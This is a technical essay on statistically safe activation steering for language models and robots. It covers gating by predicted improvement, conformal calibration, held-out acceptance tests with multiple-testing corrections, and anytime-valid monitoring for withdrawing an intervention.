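A developer can cover ordinary variation by including typos, paraphrases and other languages in the trials, so that the average gain reflects them. This doesn't protect against users who search for a wording that makes the intervention harmful. To cover those users, the developer would have to search over many wordings of each question in every trial and use the worst result as the score.

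### A gate that predicts improvement

A gate, as in conditional steering, applies the vector only to some inputs. In the opening example, a perfect gate would raise the average gain from 1.5 to 4.5 points and prevent all the harm. A rough gate that applied the vector to 90% of the inputs that benefit and 20% of those that are harmed would still raise the average gain to 3.45 points.

The closest working example comes from robotics. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, steer vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. They change the instruction and leave the activations and weights alone. A second model watches the scene and issues a new instruction, such as "put the green block in the blue bin", each time the robot replans. Rewording can also make a robot fail at a task it would otherwise have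 completed, so the system can fall back on the original instruction, which corresponds to the unsteered model.

A small network uses the task and the first camera images to predict how much the new instructions will change the success rate. The obvious rule, to steer whenever the predicted change is zero or higher, let through 38.9% of the cases in which steering did harm in simulation and 61.1% of those on a real robot arm.

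Jeong and colleagues therefore raise the threshold using a calibration set. They keep only the m calibration cases in which steering lowered the measured success rate, sort them by predicted improvement, and set the threshold at the prediction in position

k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up and α is the share of harmful cases that they are willing to let through. With 99 harmful cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th prediction from the bottom. A new harmful case from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the threshold. The argument needs no kernel and works even if the network predicts badly, although a bad network will then block many helpful interventions. With fewer than nine harmful cases, k is larger than m and the system never steers.

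With α = 10%, the share of harmful cases let through fell to 9.3% in simulation and 2.2% on the real robot. The gate still allowed 67.8% of the helpful cases in simulation, compared with 70.2% before calibration, and nearly all of them on the robot. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the success rates were:

| Rule | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 70.0% |
| Always steer | 70.9% |
| Steer if the predicted improvement is at least zero | 75.0% |
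| Steer if it reaches the calibrated threshold | 76.0% |

Always steering looked almost neutral on average, but it did harm in about 43.5% of the runs. Most of the improvement came from the predictor. Calibration added only one point to the average, but it greatly reduced the number of harmful interventions.

### What the robot guarantee conditions on

The guarantee is

P(predicted improvement ≥ threshold, given that steering is harmful) ≤ α

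It starts from the harmful cases and limits the share that gets through. It follows that harmful interventions make up at most a share α of all cases. But someone watching the robot sees the interventions that the gate allowed, and the share of those that are harmful can be far above α. The table below assumes 1,000 cases and a gate that lets through 10% of harmful cases and 68% of helpful ones:

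| Harmful cases | Helpful cases | Harmful, let through | Helpful, let through | Harmful share of allowed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10 | 612 | 1.6% |
| 435 | 565 | 44 | 384 | 10% |
| 900 | 100 | 90 | 68 | 57% |

The middle row is close to the simulation, where the two percentages happen to agree. In the last row, most interventions do harm even though the guarantee holds. A developer whose steering vector suits only a few requests could easily be in that position. To limit the harmful share of allowed interventions, the developer has to grade a random sample of them.

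The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, so the shifts that can invalidate the confidence bound can invalidate it too. The evidence for the real-robot result is weaker than it looks, because Jeong and colleagues labelled harm by task and condition and ran each combination 30 times. The 90 harmful runs implied by their figures therefore probably represent only three combinations. The 10% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 harmful cases, the true rate for a particular threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

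For a language model, noisy labels would add a difficulty. Suppose steering has no effect on a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time. If the developer compares one steered answer with one unsteered answer, the steered answer will be worse a quarter of the time. The developer would then label many harmless calibration cases as harmful, and the gate could let through more than 10% of the truly harmful cases. Sampling several steered and unsteered answers per prompt would reduce this error.

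### Gates for language models

Most gates for language models detect a kind of request or an unwanted behaviour but don't estimate the gain from steering. *GAPS* (2026) describes three designs. CAST switches the vector fully on or off. DSAS scales the vector by the output of a probe. GAPS itself steers only the components of the activation that separate the wanted concept from the unwanted one and currently look more like the unwanted one.

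A probe can detect a failure that steering does not fix. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe recognised one kind of failure with 71.6% balanced accuracy, but none of 29 steering configurations corrected it. A gate built on that probe would apply steering to the right inputs without correcting the failure. The probe was still somewhat useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, though it separated good answers from bad ones only modestly better than chance.

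Where the vector does work, such a gate can make it more effective for the same amount of damage. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) steers three models towards admitting that they don't know an answer. It compares gated and ungated steering at strengths that do equal damage on another group of questions. On questions that the models were getting wrong with low confidence, gated steering increased admissions more than ungated steering in all three models, by 29 percentage points against 25, 25 against 12, and 17 against 15.

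Nelwan and Wicaksono choose the layers separately for each question. A small network ranks the layers from the text of the question, and a classifier predicts whether "Yes" or "No" fits the trait. The gate then tries up to five layers in ranked order and keeps the number of layers that most favours the predicted answer. The classifier was wrong in 3.4% of evaluations. In the worst combination of trait, model and strength schedule, the system made about one answer in a hundred worse.

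Much of this protection came from the classifier. When Nelwan and Wicaksono replaced the ranked layers with two fixed sets, one for each predicted answer, the simpler system did at least as well in 19 of 24 comparisons. This suggests that a safe search could treat "Yes" and "No" questions as two groups with a few settings each. But a classifier that predicts the right answer about 97% of the time leaves little need for steering, and open-ended requests rarely have an answer that a classifier can predict.

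*To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the rule of steering only with enough evidence. Its method, MERA, optimises the steering direction, calibrates when and how strongly to apply it, and doesn't steer when it can't correct confidently. The paper calls the improvement provable, but a proof about measured errors doesn't by itself limit side effects or harm to a particular input.

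Another kind of guarantee starts from the cases in which the unsteered model would have done well. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use a classifier to estimate, at each token, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. Their method blocks any token that would take this probability below a threshold c. If the estimates are exact and the unsteered model answers every prompt safely with probability p, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

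(c / (1 − c)) × ((1 − p) / p)

With c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the filter changes at most 4.8% of safe answers. Real classifiers make errors, so Einbinder and colleagues instead calibrate c on a set of safe answers. For a developer who wants to protect what already works, this guarantee is more natural than the robot guarantee because it limits how many safe answers change. It doesn't cover how often the filter improves an unsafe answer.

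Steering a request by mistake also does less damage if the vector has little effect on ordinary requests. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues first train the model so that steering hardly changes its output on harmless requests, then steer only the requests that a classifier flags. Their best version prevented 44% of the attacks that had previously got past Llama 2 7B's safety training, and the model remained almost as helpful on harmless requests. But the extra training changes the weights, so the developer has to compare the retrained model with the original even when the vector is off.

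A safe search could include the gate's threshold among the settings it tunes. With the gate fully closed, the system is the unsteered model. If the gate opens on at most 2% of requests, steering at any strength can lower an average score out of 100 by at most 2 points. A developer who tolerates a 2-point drop could therefore try any strength on those requests, without choosing a kernel or raising the strength gradually from zero. But the score on each of those requests could fall by all 100 points, so the developer should check the vector offline on the same kinds of request before opening the gate at all.

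## The final acceptance test on fresh data

A search that keeps the best of many settings usually overrates the one it keeps, as the earlier example of 320 useless settings showed. Statisticians call this selection bias. For example, if 40 settings all have a true gain of zero and the developer measures each once, with a measurement error whose standard deviation is 2 points, the highest measurement will average about +4.3 points.

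A Gaussian process corrects for this only if its assumptions are right. It pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, which would cancel the bias if the prior matched the real spread of gains. But if the developer keeps a = 10 from the earlier example and treats the 40 settings as unrelated, the estimate shrinks only from 4.3 to 4.2, and with β = 2 its lower bound is +0.2. At least one useless setting would pass the better-than rule in about 57% of such searches.

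Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured how much noisy estimates can reduce the gains from planning in a related problem. They looked for the best way to merge categories of requests, so that a fixed number of graded examples could certify a system on as much traffic as possible. A planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple rule, while one that used estimates gained only 0.5 points. When they used one part of the data to propose groupings and another to choose between them, the gain rose to 6.0 points. They caution that selection bias was not the only cause of the shortfall.

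The developer can avoid selection bias by testing the chosen steering setting on inputs that weren't used to choose it. The errors that put the setting at the top of the search don't carry over to new inputs, so its average gain on them is an unbiased estimate. The developer can then use the ordinary statistics of a single average, which don't require a kernel, length scale or RKHS norm.

### The procedure

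1. The developer fixes one candidate, the metrics, a tolerance for each side effect and the number of test inputs.
2. They draw new inputs from the kind of requests the model will receive, run the steered and unsteered models on each, and grade both answers.
3. For each metric, they subtract the unsteered score from the steered one on every input, then calculate the average difference D and the standard deviation w of the differences.
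4. They compute a one-sided 95% lower bound, D − 1.645 w/√n, where n is the number of inputs.
5. They adopt the candidate if the bound for the target is above zero and the bound for every side effect is at least −ε. Otherwise they keep the unsteered model.

The test inputs must be new to the whole project, so they can't include examples that the developer used to build the vector, pick the layer or adjust the judge's instructions. If the candidate fails and the developer changes it, the old test inputs become search data, and the new version needs another fresh set. Several answers to one prompt count as one input, so the developer should average their scores first.

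Steering papers sometimes do part of this. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) runs nearly the right experiment, fitting a direction on 200 questions and testing it on 617 others. It reports an effect of 9.1 percentage points for one model, but that is the difference between strengths of −5 and +5. Most of it could come from damage done at −5, so the figure doesn't show whether +5 is better than no steering. *Representation Without Control* (2026) acknowledges that it reports average steering effects without intervals, so readers can't apply step 5.

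The procedure closely follows a method from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as which advertisement to show. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a fifth of the data to find one candidate policy and the rest to test it once. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the lower bound on its performance reaches a level chosen by the user, such as the performance of the current policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

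They search for a policy that they predict will pass the final test. They can also limit how far the candidate moves from the initial policy, so that they don't choose one that only fits the search data. They had to estimate the new policy's results from data generated by other policies, which adds a lot of noise. A steering developer can avoid that problem by running the candidate intervention directly.

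### How many inputs the test needs

To have an 80% chance of passing when the true gain is g, the developer needs about

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × w / g)²

inputs. The first number sets the 95% confidence level and the second the 80% chance. With w = 20 points and a true gain of 2, this gives about 620 inputs, or 1,240 answers. A gain of 1 point needs about 2,470 inputs and a gain of 5 only 100. With 50 inputs, a candidate with a true gain of 2 would pass just 17% of the time, so failing such a small test is weak evidence against it.

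For right-or-wrong grades, w depends on the share of grades that steering changes. If it changes 4% of them, w is about 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. If it changes 10%, w is about 32 and the developer needs about 1,540 inputs to detect the same gain. For planning, the developer can roughly estimate w from the search data. A bad estimate changes the chance of passing, but the bound remains valid because it uses the standard deviation of the fresh data.

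The search should aim for settings that have a good chance of passing. With 620 inputs and w = 20, the bound lies 1.3 points below the measured average. To pass, a setting's measured gain on the target must therefore exceed 1.3 points, and its measured loss on a side effect with a tolerance of 2 points must not exceed 0.7.

The formula in step 4 treats the average difference as normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call a method "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption like this one. Their fully safe alternative is a concentration inequality, which limits the error of an average without assuming normality. Hoeffding's inequality would work for steering, but because the differences can range from −100 to 100, it raises the requirement from 620 inputs to about 17,000. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) compared the methods on a bank's advertising data in *Reinforcement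 Learning for Strategic Recommendations* and also found the normal approximation tighter.

Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds on simulated data with occasional very high values, where the normal approximation was too cautious at small sample sizes. Steering can instead produce occasional very low values, which can make the approximation too lenient. Suppose a vector raises the score by 1 point on 99% of inputs and lowers it by 99 points on the other 1%, so that its true gain is zero. A test with 620 inputs would accept it about 13% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because a sample with few of the bad cases has a higher average and a smaller standard deviation. When rare, severe losses are plausible, the developer should use more inputs and count those failures as a separate metric.

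### One candidate and many metrics

A single candidate that must pass every test doesn't need a stricter standard for each one, although testing many things at once usually calls for it. Suppose the candidate truly exceeds the tolerance on arithmetic. The developer can accept it only if the arithmetic test passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time, and adding 66 other tests cannot raise that chance. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) makes the same argument with p-values, which measure how surprising the data would be if the candidate broke a limit. It bases the decision on the largest p-value across all the metrics.

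Requiring a candidate to pass every test makes it more likely that a good one is rejected. Suppose steering changes none of the 67 behaviours that Ong and colleagues measured, w is 20 for each and the tolerance is 2. With 620 inputs per metric, the candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all 67 is 0.8⁶⁷, or about one in three million. To have an 80% chance of passing them all, it must pass each with probability 0.8^(1/67), or 99.67%. This raises the 0.842 in the formula to 2.71, so the developer needs about 1,900 inputs per metric.

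This is more practical if a judge can grade every answer on all 67 behaviours, because the same inputs can then be used for every metric. The scores will no longer be independent, but about 1,930 inputs are enough however the scores are related, and fewer may be enough if they are positively related.

The test needs more inputs when steering causes a real loss, even one within the tolerance. If steering lowered every score by 1 point, only half the tolerance would remain, and the test would need about 7,600 inputs. Priye and colleagues give a similar example for error rates. To certify that each of 50 groups has an error rate below 10%, with an 80% chance of success for each group, the developer needs 450 examples per group if the true rate is 5%, but 13,407 if it is 9%.

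Priye and colleagues' example corrects for the number of groups, and a single group would need only 179 examples. They certify whichever groups pass, so each extra group is another chance of a false certificate. A steering developer who switched the vector on only in the groups that passed would need the same correction, but one who rejects the vector everywhere if any group fails would not need it.

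### Several candidates

Testing more candidates can also raise the chance of accepting a bad one. Thomas and colleagues point out that if each test has an error rate of δ, and a developer tests two policies and accepts either one that passes, the chance of accepting a bad policy can be as high as 2δ.

Learn Then Test is Angelopoulos and colleagues' framework for testing a list of settings. For each setting, the developer calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that it breaks a limit. With the Bonferroni correction, which is the simplest, the developer accepts a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. The probability of accepting any setting that breaks a limit is then at most δ. Because this guarantee covers all the accepted settings together, the developer can use the same data to pick the one with the best score.

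With ten candidates, each would need about 1,170 inputs instead of 620 to keep an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. The developer would have to run the ten steered models and the unsteered one on every input, producing nearly 13,000 answers. Testing a single candidate takes only 1,240, so it is usually better to use the search to narrow the list before the test.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction. The developer puts the settings in order before seeing the test data, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. A bad setting can be accepted only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives this short proof, which doesn't require the risk to rise steadily along the sequence. The guarantee holds even if the order is poor, but testing may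 then stop before it reaches a good setting.

If each setting must beat the unsteered model as well as limit side effects, the developer should start with the setting most likely to pass every test, judging by the search data. Testing from weak steering to strong is a natural order for side effects alone, but here the weakest strength would probably fail at once because it has almost no benefit. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) similarly uses an early part of the data to choose the order. It keeps only settings that no other setting beats on every score, and tests the most promising first. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) applies this procedure to a language model and returns no setting if none passes.

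*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) is the closest published match to a steering search followed by a fresh test. Its method searches with Gaussian processes on one set of data, then runs fixed-sequence tests on another. The search concentrates on settings that should only just pass, because a setting well inside the limit usually performs worse on other objectives. For instance, if the error rate must be below 5% with 90% confidence, a measured error of up to 3.5% on 5,000 test examples passes, so the search looks for settings near 3.5%.

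One experiment removed parts of a transformer to reduce the computation it needed, while limiting how much accuracy it lost compared with the full model. This applies the no-worse rule to pruning instead of steering. Across four kinds of task, the search found better settings than the alternatives in almost all cases, and trying 50 settings was enough to match a grid of more than 6,000. The guarantee comes from the final test, so it would hold even if the Gaussian processes fitted badly.

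### Abstaining in favour of the baseline

*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to policies that decide whether to treat each person. The method finds the policy with the best estimated result and others that do nearly as well. It makes these others abstain wherever they disagree with the best one, then uses a second part of the data to choose among the resulting policies. A bonus for abstaining controls how often the chosen policy abstains. Before deployment, the baseline's decision replaces every abstention, so the new policy can depart from the baseline only where it agrees with the policy that had the best estimated result.

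Trying k different bonuses gives k candidates. The method tests them in turn on held-out data with the bound

estimated gain − z × (standard deviation) / √n

and returns the first candidate whose bound is above zero. If none passes, the baseline stays in place. The sequence continues after a failure, unlike in fixed-sequence testing, so every candidate has a chance to pass and the method needs a Bonferroni correction. With five candidates and δ = 5%, z rises from 1.64 to 2.33.

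Sawarni and colleagues ran simulations that varied the noise and the room for improvement over the baseline, repeating each setting 100 times. They compared their method with two versions of high-confidence policy improvement and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the best estimated result. In more than 2,000 repetitions, their method kept its rate of false acceptances at or below the intended 5%.

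With 500 samples or fewer, the simpler method performed better. With 1,000 or more, the new method found improvements most often, and the policies it accepted had the largest average gain. The correction for testing multiple candidates may explain part of this reversal. In the steering example, it raises the number of inputs required from 620 for one candidate to about 1,000 for five.

These results come from synthetic data, so they show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold in practice. The method decides only whether to treat. Sawarni and colleagues leave choosing a dose, which would correspond to steering strength, for future work. A developer could still use the method to decide which requests to steer at a fixed strength.

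### Checking the results as they arrive

Like the bounds used during a search, the bound in step 4 needs a correction if the developer checks it repeatedly. Without this correction, a developer who kept collecting data until the bound rose above zero would eventually accept even a useless vector.

*Anytime-valid* bounds allow continuous checking. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with W = 1 and bets that steering helps. After each new paired difference D, on a scale from −100 to 100, the developer multiplies W by

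1 + λD/100

where λ is a stake between 0 and 1, chosen before the result is known. If the true gain is zero or negative, the gambler can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that W ever reaches 20 to 5%. The developer can check W after every answer and adopt the vector when it reaches 20.

With w = 20 and a true gain of 2, the best stake is about 0.5. W then reaches 20 after about 600 inputs on average, and within about 870 inputs in 80% of cases, compared with 620 for the fixed test. In practice the developer must learn a good stake during the test, which takes more inputs. But a much better candidate can pass early.

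Repeating the whole search and test also raises the chance of a wrong acceptance. Thomas and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that keeps looking for better policies as data arrive. The correction to their paper, *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017), gives the limit on the chance of a wrong acceptance over k rounds as kδ, not 2δ. With δ = 5% in each round, that chance could be as high as 50% over ten rounds. A developer who plans ten rounds should therefore test at 0.5% in each to keep the total at or below 5%.

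### When to withdraw an intervention

The result of the acceptance test applies only to the kind of inputs it used. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, took rules for withholding unreliable answers, calibrated them on one dataset and applied them to another. The fixed rules missed their error target in 14 of 16 transfers. An anytime-valid monitor certified none of the 16, so it didn't approve a system that had stopped meeting the target, though it couldn't make the answers reliable.

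A developer can monitor steering by continuing to score both models on a sample of live requests. To detect harm, the developer reverses the bet, multiplying W by 1 + λ(−ε − D)/100, and withdraws the vector if W reaches 20. If the loss stays within the tolerance ε, W has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

The alarm can be slow. If the tolerance is 2 points and the true loss is 4, it takes about 600 graded pairs on average. An operator who grades one request in a hundred would serve 60,000 requests before it went off. Since a mistaken withdrawal only returns users to the unsteered model, the operator can reasonably accept more false alarms. Withdrawing at W = 5 allows a 20% chance of a false alarm and cuts the average delay to about 325 pairs. After a confirmed dangerous answer, the operator should withdraw the steering without waiting for a statistical test.

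An alarm of this kind also reverses the burden of proof, because the vector stays on until the data show harm. The developer can avoid this by letting each approval expire after a fixed period or after any change to the model, then requiring a new acceptance test.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) includes a version of this idea in a monitor for specialised language models. Its example is a hospital where at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. The monitor keeps a separate bet for each confidence threshold and uses the most permissive threshold it has certified. When conditions may have changed, it can discard old certificates and start a new period. The first period receives 61% of the total error allowance, the second 15% and the third 7%, and the shares keep shrinking so that the allowance never runs out.

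They compared ten methods on streams of questions from eight specialist benchmarks, on deliberately difficult orderings and on models that continued to train. Only their own method met their validity standard and kept releasing answers in every case. The guarantee covers only failures that the automatic check can detect, and it allows some excess above the limit while few answers have been released. It applies to a gate on outputs, so a steering version would have to compare each steered answer with an unsteered one.

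### Comparison with the Gaussian process bound

The fresh test needs less data than the Gaussian process bound, because the bound has to hold for every setting after every trial. In the worked example, each trial used 100 prompts with w = 20, giving a noise standard deviation of 2. If the measurements at strength 0.5 average exactly +2, the fresh test passes with 271 inputs. The formal Gaussian process bound needs 19 trials (1,900 inputs) with B = 1 and about 185 trials (18,500 inputs) with B = 10.

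Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same kind of difference without Gaussian processes. A single bound that covered all settings at once performed much worse than testing the settings in sequence. They note that bounding every setting is a harder problem than the final choice requires.

| | Gaussian process bound | Fresh test |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every setting, throughout the search | One candidate, after the search |
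| Main assumptions | Suitable kernel, limit on the norm, independent noise | Independent inputs like those in use, nearly normal average |
| Untried settings | Estimates them from similar ones | Gives no information about them |
| Effect of a wrong kernel | Can make the bound invalid | Can produce a poor candidate, but the test stays valid |

The advantage of the Gaussian process is that it needs fewer trials. Testing each of 320 combinations of layer and strength on 620 inputs would take almost 200,000 steered answers, even before any correction for multiple testing. A search of 40 trials with 100 prompts each takes 4,000 answers, and the final test adds 1,240. The developer can also use β = 2 during an offline search without having to trust it, because a poor estimate only wastes trials, and the developer uses the final test to decide whether to adopt the vector.

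Neither method corrects a biased judge or covers behaviours that nobody measured. The fresh test also comes too late to protect anyone during the search, so a developer who runs trials on real users still needs a limit on what the search may try.
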